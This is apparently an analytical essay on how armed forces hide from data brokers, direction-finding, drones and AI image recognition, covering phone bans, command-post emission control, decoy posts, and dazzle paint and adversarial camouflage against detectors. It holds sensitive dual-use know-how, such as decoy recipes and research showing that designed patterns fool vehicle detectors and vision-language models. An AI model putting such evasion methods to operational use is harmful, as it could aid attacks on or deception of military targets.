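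A photograph can reveal where it was taken even without a location tag. In June 2025 Bellingcat asked 20 AI models to locate the same 25 travel photographs. Three OpenAI models did better than Google Lens, the image-search tool that investigators commonly used. When Bellingcat repeated the test in August, the newer GPT-5 did worse than those earlier models. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 11 models on 500 photographs of the kind people share, including selfies, and found that the models consistently located them better than non-experts did. These models are more than a year old, and stronger ones are now available. Some photographs, such as one of the inside of a tent, still contain few clues to their location.

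It is less clear how often such systems are wrong in real investigations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a problem, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated, reporting a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. The review also found no tests of agents against people trying to mislead them, as soldiers would by planting false posts. High test scores can also overstate what models can do in practice. GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, against 72% for human experts, but in another study no model did acceptable work on the hardest parts of a real analyst's job, such as describing who was behind an attack.

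Sometimes a single post can help an attacker without sophisticated analysis. On 17 July 2026, during a deadly Iranian attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, an American service member wearing camera glasses filmed the run to a bunker, and the video appeared on Instagram. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, referred to the video in a letter to troops, which Reuters obtained and reported in *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (2026). Cooper argued that Iran knows when it has fired but may not know whether a weapon missed by 50 metres or hit a crowded building. A video can show this within minutes, long before the next satellite pass, and the attacker can then decide whether to fire again.

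Cooper's point about speed is sound. But he also blamed news organisations for publishing lists of damage while Democrats in Congress were asking for more information about it. An old list of destroyed buildings helps Iran much less with a second salvo than a live video does.

### How the United States, Russia, Ukraine and China have responded

The four countries have put their main efforts in different places.

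| Country | Phones | Posts and messaging | Commercial data and networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Personal phones allowed in the Middle East, with limits on location features | Warnings to troops, with stricter rules in some units | Limits on sales of location data to six countries |
| Russia | A 2019 law bans smartphones on duty, with later exceptions for military work | The same law bars soldiers from posting about their service | Companies must store Russians' personal data in Russia |
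| Ukraine | Widely used at the front, under unit rules | Publishing troop movements became a crime in 2022; Telegram banned from official devices in 2024, with exceptions | Phone companies blocked Russian phones from roaming in 2022 |
| China | Registered phones, with limits on where and when soldiers use them | Rules from 2025 restrict online military information | Rules from 2021 restrict the export of traffic data from around military sites |

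US Central Command (CENTCOM) issued a policy on location features in December 2025, with restrictions that tighten as the threat level rises. Its commander ordered the strictest level on 28 February, the day the war began. CENTCOM tells personnel to disable location features when they don't need them, but warns that this does not always switch them off completely.

Disabling the advertising ID took longer. In April CENTCOM said that personalised advertising was turned off on government phones, but that users could still change a second setting, for ad targeting. Wyden and the other lawmakers took this to mean that the ID was still active. The Army later said that the ID had been disabled by default on its Apple and Android phones since at least February, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (2026). These accounts may be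 compatible, since users can sometimes reverse a default. The Air Force did not disable the ID until around July, more than four months into the war.

Zach Edwards, co-founder of the advertising privacy company Decryptads, welcomed the change because it should keep these phones' locations out of bulk sales by many vendors. He cautioned that apps could still track people in more complicated ways by combining technical details of the device with network or location data. The change covers only military devices. Michael Stokes, a former CIA official whose company sells secure communications, told the Financial Times that government employees often use their own smartphones instead of secure ones, or carry both.

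The American limits on data sales have gaps too. They took effect in April 2025, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS, and cover China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Brokers may not sell those countries location data on more than 1,000 American devices, or on any device at one of 736 listed government sites. Senator Ron Wyden's office noted in a letter of 21 May 2026 that the list omits CIA headquarters. A broker in a country with weak privacy laws can also buy the data and resell it to Iran. A buyer who set up a website in Singapore, as Sherman's team did, would look like an ordinary customer.

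Congress has considered broader measures. Warren, Sanders and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* in July. An earlier version would have banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive personal information at all, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Such a ban would stop American brokers from reselling the data, but it would not cover data that foreign companies collect themselves. Other measures protect fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a requirement that contracts to supply secure phones to senior defence officials and people in sensitive roles include ways to hide or change persistent identifiers. Crane's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a pilot programme to test technology that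 reduces the signals apps give off.

The US government also has a reason to keep the market open, because it is a customer. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2022 that it buys location data, including data from inside the United States, and searches it without a warrant. Sherman argues that privacy gaps left open for national security can end up threatening national security. He seems right, at least for forces deployed abroad, whose opponents can buy from the same brokers.

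China comes closest to controlling the data at its source. Its 2021 rules on vehicle data treat data on the flow of people and vehicles around military areas as "important data", which companies must store in China and can export only after a security assessment. Cars are an increasingly important source, and Sherman told the Senate that some transmit their location every few seconds, accurate to within inches. When Congress asked whether government vehicles in the Middle East were sending locations to their manufacturers, CENTCOM referred the question to the individual services. China's approach is untested in a major war, and it would protect Chinese forces less well abroad, where foreign networks and apps would handle more of their data.

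### Why phone bans fail

A ban on phones needs almost perfect compliance to hide a large group. If each soldier independently has a 2% chance of leaving a traceable phone on, the chance that a group of n soldiers has at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each soldier independently has a 2% chance of leaving a phone on, the chance that at least one phone is on is about 18% for a team of ten and 87% for a company of 100. Bringing the company's risk below 10% would require cutting each soldier's chance to about 0.1%. One phone is weak evidence, since it could belong to a cook or a neighbour, but it can prompt an opponent to look at the place with a better sensor. Soldiers also copy each other, so a careless unit may have dozens of phones on while a disciplined one has none.

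Training could reduce mistakes, but GAO found in 2025 that nine of the ten Pentagon components it examined did not train staff consistently on the risks of public digital information. Eight did not assess the threat in all the required areas. Most looked only at operational security, so they would tend to miss dangers such as criminals or spies approaching a soldier's family.

Commanders are also reluctant to take phones away because it hurts morale. In late July, Reuters reported that some troops in Jordan had been told to expect to lose their phones within days. This worried families who were already reading Iranian claims of deadly strikes. Soldiers who can't tell their families they are safe have a strong reason to hide a second phone, which is harder for a commander to manage than a permitted phone with the right settings.

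Soldiers at the front also need phones for their work. John Doyle, a former special forces sergeant whose company Cape sells a privacy-focused phone service, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that both armies in Ukraine rely heavily on commercial phone networks to coordinate operations, even though each uses phone locations to target the other. Doyle has a commercial interest in the problem, but Russia's experience supports his account. In July 2024, its parliament moved to let commanders detain soldiers for carrying phones in the war zone. After soldiers and bloggers protested that units needed the devices to direct drones and share coordinates, legislators added an exception for military tasks. There were more complaints in February 2026, when Russia began slowing Telegram, which many units used to communicate.

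Complete compliance with a phone ban can also give a unit away, as sudden radio silence can. If hundreds of phones at a barracks disappear from location data on the same evening, observers look for that kind of change. In January 2025 Le Monde reported a similar pattern among the crews of French nuclear submarines, who can't post runs at sea. Some sailors' Strava activity stopped and resumed at about the same times, which revealed when their patrols had probably taken place.

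Bayes' rule shows why the timing of a phone ban matters. If a unit's phones go offline before 60% of deployments but on only 2% of ordinary days, the likelihood ratio is 30, and an observer who gave a deployment a 1% chance should raise that to about 23% when the phones go offline. If commanders also collect phones on a random 30% of ordinary days, the ratio falls to about 2 and the estimate rises only to about 2%, but soldiers lose their phones on almost one ordinary day in three.

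## Emission control and smaller command posts

Emission control means limiting radio, radar and other transmissions so that an opponent can't use them to locate a force. An army can collect its soldiers' phones before a battle, but it still needs radios. Emission control matters most at command posts, where a commander's staff plan operations, follow the fighting and pass on orders, because destroying one can leave thousands of soldiers without direction.

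In Iraq and Afghanistan, American staffs worked in large groups of connected tents that soldiers nicknamed "TOC Mahals", after the tactical operations centres inside them. According to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* (2026), Army officials wrote in a 2026 doctrine note that using such a post against a modern opponent would be "suicidal". Armies are now making their command posts smaller, spreading them out and reducing their electronic emissions. Ukrainian experience suggests that this helps, but also that hiding in a basement works better than driving around. American exercises have not yet shown how the new posts would fare against large numbers of drones.

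### What gives a command post away

The US Army's *Adapt or Die* lists physical, electromagnetic, thermal and acoustic signatures. A command post's tents and trucks make a recognisable shape from above, with wheel tracks leading to it. Its radios, Wi-Fi routers and satellite terminals transmit, and its generators give off heat and noise. A farm may have a generator, and a supply unit has trucks, but few places other than a command post have all of these around a cluster of antennas. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the US 4th Infantry Division, told DefenseScoop that the old dishes and transmissions let an enemy say, "Oh, I know exactly what that is."

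Command posts have grown because their staffs have grown. In *At the Other Side of the Hill*, a study of battlefield surveillance for the French institute Ifri, Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024) describe how specialists, servers and data links were added over decades. A French division's command post now needs eight kilometres of cable.

An opponent can locate a transmitter by taking its bearing from two places and seeing where the lines cross. The result is rough. If each bearing could be wrong by two degrees either way, the error on each side at a distance of 20 kilometres is:

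20 km × tan 2° ≈ 0.7 km

Two such bearings crossing at right angles put the transmitter in a square about 1.4 kilometres across, with an area of about two square kilometres. That is a lot of ground to shell, but an analyst can search it quickly.

Suppose a satellite image covers 400 square kilometres, and software marks 200 groups of vehicles or tents that could be the command post. With only the image, an analyst has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the right one. The square from the radio fix covers 0.5% of the area, so it should contain the real post and about one of the other 199 candidates, which leaves the analyst about two places to check.

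Russian forces use a faster version of this method, with a drone in place of the satellite. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned (2024) summarised a manual that Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces wrote for battalion posts. According to the manual, Russian operators trace radio emissions to an approximate location, then send a drone to look for details such as the white dish of a Starlink satellite internet terminal. They often target the area less than 15 minutes after a high-power radio transmits.

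### What the manuals now require

In 2022, the US Army released a new edition of FM 3-0, its main operations manual. Breaking Defense reported that Lieutenant General Milford Beagle told soldiers at the time, "We must account for being under constant enemy observation." The Army revised the manual in March 2025. One of its imperatives now tells commanders to guard against being watched at all times, and another tells them to let a sensor, an uncrewed system or as small a unit as they can manage meet the enemy first.

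Both imperatives have precedents, although the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) presents them as new and attributes them to the threat from drones. Beagle was already warning of constant observation, and the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) already advised units to try to make contact with sensors and unmanned systems first. The revision made that advice more prominent and asked commanders to counter observation as well as allow for it. The 2022 edition also links operational security to deception, since a staff that wants an enemy to believe a false plan has to hide the real one. The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13*, a companion manual on information, extends the concern to the images that soldiers create.

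The bigger change for command posts came in 2026 with Army Doctrine Note 1-26, *Employing Command and Control Nodes*. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), a video from the US military's media service, explains that the note replaces a single static headquarters with a network of smaller nodes. Leaders must balance eight factors, including mobility, dispersion and signature management. An existing Army manual on command posts, quoted in a 2026 U.S. Army publication, had already warned of the drawback of such measures: "Survivability is often obtained at the price of effectiveness."

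Marine infantry similarly assume that a battalion of about 700 can reduce its signature but never hide it completely, so its positions need to be small, dispersed, camouflaged and temporary.

British officers have looked for staff who can work away from the front. Wavell Room (2023), a British military website, describes plans to deploy only the people and equipment that are needed and leave the rest somewhere safe. The French Army rewrote its deception doctrine in 2024 to take account of better surveillance. Garnier and Néron-Bancel recommend a return to concealment, dispersal and discretion, by which they mean leaving fewer digital and radio traces. They think a command post only has to look too unimportant to be worth striking, and don't expect it to become invisible.

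*Hider-Finder Competition, Deception, and Ground Manoeuvre on the “Transparent Battlefield”* argues that small and medium-sized armies should spend their money on defeating an enemy's sensors instead of copying American networks. Low prices make this attractive. France reportedly ordered 3,000 nets that hide equipment from radar and infrared sensors for $21.6 million, or $7,200 each, and a Ukrainian company makes a decoy howitzer for about $1,000. But the article's advice is mainly for armies that plan to defend their own territory; an army that has to advance also needs to find its enemy.

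### Transmitting less

A command post can rarely stay silent for long, so the Ukrainian manual concentrates on making it transmit less. It bans hand-held radios and mobile phones at the post, restricts Wi-Fi, and tells soldiers to place routers at or below ground level. It advises against high-frequency radios because their signals are strong and easy to recognise. A unit that must use them should choose the lowest power setting, add relay stations, and put hills or buildings between the antennas and the enemy.

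Lowering a radio's transmission power shrinks the area in which an enemy can detect it. In open space, the distance at which a given receiver can detect a signal is proportional to the square root of the transmission power, so turning a radio down from 50 watts to 5 cuts that distance by about two-thirds.

Short transmissions give direction finders less time to locate the radio. A radio sending 16,000 bits a second can transmit a 200-character text (1,600 bits) in a tenth of a second, while reading it aloud takes about 15 seconds. A good receiver can still catch a short burst, but only if it is already listening on the right frequency.

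Soldiers can also place the antenna away from the staff and connect the two by cable. Ellis's command vehicle can run about a quarter of a mile (400 metres) of fibre-optic cable into a building. A shell aimed at the antenna would then miss the staff. The separation helps less against a drone, because one that searches the whole 1.4-kilometre square from the earlier example may find both when they are only 400 metres apart.

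Cable can replace some radio links. Breaking Defense mentions fibre-optic lines between basement hideouts as a cheap improvement that uses widely available technology. The French Army is also studying Li-Fi, which uses light to send data up to five metres and could replace some of the wiring inside a post.

The Ukrainian manual prefers basements for command posts because they block radio emissions as well as shell fragments. Battalion posts are usually two to five kilometres from the front, with a separate supply post about ten kilometres back so that truck traffic doesn't reveal the commander's location. The manual warns against using schools, town halls and marked bomb shelters, partly because anyone can find many of these buildings on Google Maps. It also tells units to fly a drone over their own post to see what the enemy would see.

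The 4th Infantry Division has tried a different approach, which its soldiers call "hiding in the spectrum". Ellis's vehicle can switch between network types to use whichever kind of transmission is most common nearby. This requires enough other traffic to hide in. In empty country, a lone commercial signal could stand out as clearly as soldiers' jogging routes did on Strava's map.

### Splitting up the staff

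The division tested its new arrangement in Colorado in May 2026, during the Ivy Mass exercise. A year earlier it had fought from three large command posts, mainly because the staff had to gather around satellite dishes. At Ivy Mass, the staff worked from small nodes miles apart, using voice calls, text chat and shared digital maps. Major Dave Hickox's node, which helped direct the division's strikes, took about 30 minutes to set up or take down. He didn't know exactly where the other half of his team was, an idea he said would probably have terrified him eight months earlier.

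Splitting a large command post into small nodes improves the odds even if the enemy still finds some of them. The table assumes that a large post has a 20% chance of being destroyed on any day and a small node 5%, that these risks are independent, and that staff are spread evenly across the nodes.

| Layout | Daily risk to each | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing a third or more of the staff |
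|---|---|---|---|
| Three large posts | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| Twelve small nodes | 5% | 46% | about 0.2% |

The division loses something about as often in either case, but with twelve nodes it rarely loses much in one day. The weak point is the assumption that the enemy finds each node independently. If every node has the same vehicles and network traffic patterns, an enemy who learns to recognise one may find several.

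Ellis believed that an enemy would now find his posts much harder to detect, comparing the task to finding "a needle in a stack of needles". The exercise was a mild test of that belief. DefenseScoop's reporter visited roughly a dozen nodes and units over several days, saw one drone in two days, and met no troops with their own counter-drone equipment. Soldiers did face real jamming, but Warrant Officer Jacob Wiley, an electronic warfare specialist, had no equipment to measure the signals around his own position and had to rely on teams farther forward. Ellis gave no figure for how many nodes the opposing force found.

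The Army has worked on the problem for years. *Army units must trim command posts, add drones to survive* (South, 2024) reported that units were already testing smaller posts at the National Training Center in California and overseas. In *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts*, Justin Lynch (2026), a former soldier who has taken part in several training exercises, blames the slow progress on incentives. He writes that evaluators mainly judge how well a staff plans, and people plan best when they sit together. Exercise planners are also reluctant to let a simulated missile take a staff out of action for days, because staffs get few chances to practise for combat. Commanders respond by building large posts that would not survive a real war.

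Lynch wants evaluators to fail any headquarters that the opposing force can detect and strike, however good its plans are. He sensibly requires the opposing force to find the post with realistic methods first, because American training areas have so few buildings that it could otherwise guess where the post is.

### Whether a post should move

Mark Kitz, an Army official responsible for communications networks, said the lesson from Ukraine for command posts below division level is that "you have to move," according to Defense.info's *The U.S. Army Works Transformation*. Lynch concluded from the same war that relocating a post is a high-risk choice and that exercises should stop treating it as a routine requirement.

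The published times favour Lynch, at least close to the front:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Hickox's node sets up or packs up | about 30 minutes |
| Russia targets an area after a high-power transmission | often under 15 minutes |
| Russia strikes a target after detecting it, at its fastest | 3 minutes |

The last figure comes from *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace* (Turner, 2026), a paper by a US Army captain. A crew that starts packing when it transmits would still be taking down its nets when the shells arrived. Staying connected while driving, as Hickox's team planned to do, avoids the delay but leaves the vehicle in the open. Lynch writes that near the Ukrainian front even a single truck is likely to be seen, and that attack drones, unlike unguided artillery, can hit it while it moves. According to the Ukrainian manual, setting up and moving a command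 post are among the most dangerous things a unit can do.

Kitz's advice makes more sense against an enemy who relies on rough radio fixes and artillery, or for posts beyond the reach of most small drones. Lynch prefers civilian buildings and underground shelters, though he acknowledges that these are harder to set up than a vehicle and that an enemy has more time to find a fixed site, especially where the local population is hostile.

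A long stay in one place also gives slower sources, such as commercial satellite images, time to reveal a command post, so a basement protects the staff only if nothing outside shows they are there. The Ukrainian manual therefore tells staff to sleep close to where they work and to keep vehicles and people away from the entrance.

### Decoy posts and small-unit deception

Russian forces locate a command post by its radio signals and then send a drone, a sequence that a decoy post can exploit. The Ukrainian manual recommends drawing attention to an empty position with a transmitter that imitates a relay station or a mobile team that imitates a staff's radio traffic. Soldiers then make the position look occupied. They paint a pot lid white to resemble a Starlink dish and lay cables to it, hang trousers on a line, and leave cigarette butts about. They also set out wrecked vehicles to resemble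 a motor pool, under nets that deliberately leave them partly visible.

Each detail supports the others, so the drone's camera seems to confirm the radio fix. The enemy wastes time on checks and may also waste an expensive missile.

American units have had similar successes in exercises. *Train to Lie* (Shaw, 2026), an article by a US Army cavalry officer in Alaska, describes a brigade that built a false command post from physical decoys and transmitters during a Pacific exercise. An Army team supporting the exercise later confirmed that it had identified the false post and was ready to jam it. The team did not observe the real post, where staff had given their Wi-Fi devices misleading names. In Alaska, Shaw's soldiers left "ghost radios" transmitting beside heated, empty tents and made false snowmobile trails around them. The opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone, saw the heat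 and the trails, and occasionally launched attack drones at a tent kilometres from anyone.

Shaw complains that such tricks depend on individual officers. He writes that the Army's deception manual, FM 3-13.4, covers only brigades and larger formations, and that schools teach little about deception by small units. This matters because a drone can now show one squad's position to a senior commander with artillery to use against it. Shaw proposes giving squad and platoon leaders standing permission for small deceptions, such as a single false transmitter, if they notify a superior. Larger deceptions would need approval from higher up. Without that approval, a company commander who renames a Wi-Fi device "Brigade Main" might draw an attack towards the headquarters that the brigade is trying to hide.

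Shaw's examples are all successes, mostly from exercises he took part in, so they don't show how often decoys fail. The gap in doctrine is also a little narrower than he suggests. In 2022, FM 3-0 described attempts to mislead the enemy as fundamental to planning wherever possible, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned published the Ukrainian recipes in 2024. But a general instruction and an optional pamphlet don't amount to training, and his main point seems right. The kit he suggests, of thermal blankets and decoy antennas, would cost little to try.

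The Army may also assign some of this work to uncrewed systems. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for these systems in the Army's new concept of operations. A drone or robot vehicle could carry a false transmitter away from the soldiers it protects without exposing a crew at the decoy.

### The links that drones and AI need

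Radio silence slows a unit down. If a post transmits only during one short window each hour, a request that arises at a random moment waits 30 minutes on average, and the reply comes an hour after that. An enemy who can detect and strike a target within three minutes could do so 30 times in those 90 minutes.

Soldiers can reduce the delay by agreeing on more in advance, so units can follow a plan without asking for instructions. They also need to work without electronic aids. Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reported in December that the Army is re-emphasizing basic skills because soldiers may lose satellite navigation and radio in a future war. The same skills help a unit that has chosen to turn its equipment off.

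Drones and AI, however, increase the need for bandwidth. Garnier and Néron-Bancel write that Ukrainian posts could not use their drones' video without the 100 megabits a second that Starlink provides. Such a link can carry 62,500 texts of 200 characters every second. The US Army's new command network includes language models for intelligence and artillery work, and their usefulness depends on the data that reaches them. American signal officers told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian units constantly need more bandwidth, even while sensors and drones are being used to find their command posts.

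Commanders often prioritise their view of the battlefield even when this makes their own troops easier to spot. According to Garnier and Néron-Bancel, Ukrainian headquarters repeatedly refused to provide smoke for units in contact with the enemy because it would have blocked the view from their own drones. Software could ease this trade-off by analysing video close to where the drone operates and sending only the target's coordinates, which requires far less transmission than live video. However, commanders who want to watch the battle will still ask for the video.

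Turner calls communication equipment a critical liability and points out that Ukraine loses more than 3,000 Motorola radios and 300 Starlink terminals a month. These figures don't show how many of the devices gave away their positions. Soldiers carry radios everywhere, so an army under constant attack would lose many of them even if the enemy could not detect their signals.

### Drones and direction-finding compared with open sources

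Most of these changes respond to drones and radio direction-finding, and relatively few to public data. The US Army cites drones as the reason for its new imperatives. The Center for Army Lessons Learned names drones, artillery and electronic warfare as the main threats to command posts in Ukraine. In September 2026 the American task force for drone defence issued a guidebook for troops on hiding from drones, according to Nieberg (2026). The public sources mentioned in the Ukrainian manual are mainly online maps and talkative neighbours.

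Near the front, the enemy doesn't need to buy commercial satellite images of what its own drones can observe, largely because the drones are faster. A drone already overhead can confirm a radio fix in minutes, while a customer may wait hours for a satellite image.

The balance probably shifts with distance from the front. Garnier and Néron-Bancel note that valid targets are harder to identify farther back. Fewer drones reach that far, so an opponent has to rely more on satellites, purchased radio detections and posts by local people. Headquarters there are also larger and stay in place longer, which gives software time to combine those sources.

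## Painted trucks and tyres on bombers to confuse image recognition

Radio silence does not hide a truck from a drone's camera. In late May 2026, photographs spread online of Russian military trucks covered in bold white stripes. The stripes make the trucks easier for a person to notice, but analysts think the crews were trying to confuse the image-recognition software in Ukrainian drones. Russia probably had a similar purpose when it began laying tyres on the wings of its bombers in 2023.

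The idea is technically sound because image-recognition software often fails on objects that look unlike those in its training data. But experiments suggest that an arbitrary pattern is much less effective than one designed against a detector, and paint helps mainly when no person is watching the video.

### What the photographs show

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in at least two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, dates one early report to 30 May. The handful of photographs can't establish how many trucks Russia has painted.

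The timing supports the usual explanation. Ukraine had recently stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply routes, and an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said the drones could reach 250 kilometres (Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). The officer said AI helps identify targets and guides the drone in the last part of its flight. One model, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that an operator can select an object, which the software may have flagged, and leave the drone to finish the attack.

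A Russian blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet system, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). That makes the purpose likely, but the claim comes from a blogger's caption, not an official explanation. Another comment from the same circle of bloggers expressed doubt that the paint would work on modern AI.

Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres on a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base, and DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 on each wing at Olenya, an Arctic base. Some observers thought they were improvised armour. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) instead describes them as a way to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with stored pictures of the target. The War Zone's original article suggested that the rubber would break up the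 aircraft's infrared signature, at a time when Ukraine was adapting its Neptune missile to hit targets on land.

The War Zone says an American official later confirmed this. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". This is good evidence that the trick can work on some software. But Moore was explaining why armed forces need to retrain their models quickly, and in the quoted remarks she gave no test results and did not say how she knew Russia's intentions.

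Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spider's Web, was a poor test of whether tyres confuse image recognition. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes footage of drones closing in on Tu-95s and landing on two A-50 radar aircraft, one of which had tyres on its wings. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said the tyres had not saved the aircraft, though they might stop some debris (Vialko, in *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia's bombers*). But Ukraine had trained human operators to aim at fuel tanks and other weak points, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025), and a person can recognise a bomber under a few tyres. AI also played some part, since UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine trained it on aircraft at a museum in Poltava. The footage doesn't show what the software could have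 found without an operator.

### Why an unfamiliar pattern can work

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained the weakness to RFE/RL. The software learns from labelled training images which colours, textures and patterns go with each label. If nearly all the trucks in those images are plain green, the detector may depend on large green surfaces and the outline of the cab. White stripes break up the surfaces and create edges where the truck has none.

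Paint lowers the confidence score that the detector gives a truck. A drone that raises an alert only above 0.5, for example, would fly past a truck whose score had fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of examples the software learned from.

The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised high-contrast patterns for ships in 1917 so that submarine crews would misjudge their range and course. The ships remained perfectly visible. Camouflage can have quite different aims, which call for different patterns:

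| Aim | How the designer chooses the pattern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blend in for human eyes | Match the colours and textures of the surroundings | Fails when the vehicle moves to a different background |
| Look unfamiliar to software | Pick something unlike the vehicles in likely training images | People notice it, and software can learn it |
| Defeat a particular detector | Use a computer to search for patterns that lower the detector's score | May fail against another detector, in other colours or from another angle |

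The Russian stripes appear to be meant only to make the vehicles look unfamiliar. They don't blend in, and nothing in the photographs suggests that anyone designed them to fool a specific Ukrainian detector.

### Camouflage experiments in 2026

Researchers design a pattern to defeat a detector by repeatedly adjusting the pattern and keeping the changes that lower the detector's confidence. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, did this with an image generator that also matched each vehicle to its surroundings or to something common in the scene, such as trees. The US Army's research laboratory funded the work. One test used 728 aerial images of cars in New Zealand. The scores below are average precision out of 100, which falls when a detector misses cars or raises false alarms.

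| Detector | Did the researchers design patterns against it? | Ordinary cars | Camouflaged cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 98 | 18 to 28 |
| ViTDet | Yes | 98 | 11 to 14 |
| YOLOv5 | No | 97 | 32 to 39 |
| YOLOv8 | No | 95 | 19 to 25 |

The patterns also worked on detectors that the researchers had not used to design them, so an army could not rely on switching detectors. They worked on language models that accept images too, whose accuracy at detecting whether a vehicle was present fell from 96% to about 11%.

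Nearly all of this work was done by digitally editing the camouflage into existing photographs. In the one physical experiment, the researchers projected patterns onto small 3D-printed models, and Faster R-CNN's confidence clearly fell. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes in viewing angle, all of which matter for a moving truck.

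A printed pattern can be much less effective. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof stickers using only colours their printer could reproduce. In simulation, the stickers raised the failure rate of four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points more than a control sticker of the same size did. The researchers then photographed printed stickers on two die-cast model vehicles. In 21 trials at heights equivalent to those in the simulation, the detector found the vehicle every time.

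Twenty-one failures don't prove that the stickers never work. If each trial has a chance p of success, the chance of no successes in 21 trials is (1 − p)²¹. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

That does not rule out the 12.1% success rate that the researchers had found in simulation. Success in the simulation against software that labels each pixel of an image fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% above 50 metres, partly because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Broad stripes over a whole truck would stay visible from farther away.

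Two other studies concern people, whose clothes move and fold. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a German study, digitally dressed computer-generated people in patterns that resemble military camouflage. The best pattern cut a YOLOv10 detector's average precision from 0.70 to 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers kept the shapes and changed the colours. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested patterned clothing digitally, where it evaded Faster R-CNN 93% of the time and YOLOv8 about 66%. They then printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed them outdoors with a drone, and the printed version still fooled several detectors.

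These results suggest that stripes chosen by eye are unlikely to work well. In the German study, the detector still easily found people wearing random patterns in the same colours, with a score of 0.70, and the control stickers on vehicles also did little. The comparison isn't exact, because the Russian paint has higher contrast and covers nearly the whole truck. A military detector trained mostly on standard green vehicles may also be more likely than a general one to miss a striped truck.

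### Human operators and other sensors

Humphreys says a person can easily see through the disguise. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The Azov officer told Altman that his unit's policy is the same, but added that the whole process could run without a person if necessary.

An operator who approves the final strike may still depend on software to find the truck. Newdick thinks the paint is probably aimed at this search, and is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck for themselves. Suppose the software recognises 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and an operator notices some of those it misses:

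| Who watches the video | Missed trucks the operator notices (plain, striped) | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per drone | 60%, 90% | 96% | 94% |
| One operator for several drones | 10%, 20% | 91% | 52% |
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 90% | 40% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern would hold for a wide range of values. Paint offers almost no protection against an attentive operator but a lot against a drone searching for targets on its own. It could therefore hamper Ukraine even if it never fools operators, because each operator could supervise fewer drones.

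Paint also does little against sensors that don't depend on visible colour. Ukrainian drones reportedly use thermal as well as ordinary cameras. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, told Modern Ghana that dazzle would offer "very little protection" if heat is the main means of detection. Radar satellites would still pick up the metal. Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI says much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

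The rule for combining alerts from a drone's cameras can matter as much as the cameras themselves. Suppose the ordinary camera misses 60% of striped trucks, the thermal camera misses 20% of trucks whether striped or not, and their errors are unrelated. If an alert from either camera is enough, the drone misses 12% of striped trucks. If both must agree, it misses 68%. An attacker who requires agreement to reduce false alarms is therefore easier to fool.

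The stripes could help the attacker. Newdick points out that engineers could train a drone to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. Stripes also mark a KAMAZ as almost certainly military on roads shared with civilian traffic, where a plain one might belong to a construction company.

### Repainting against retraining

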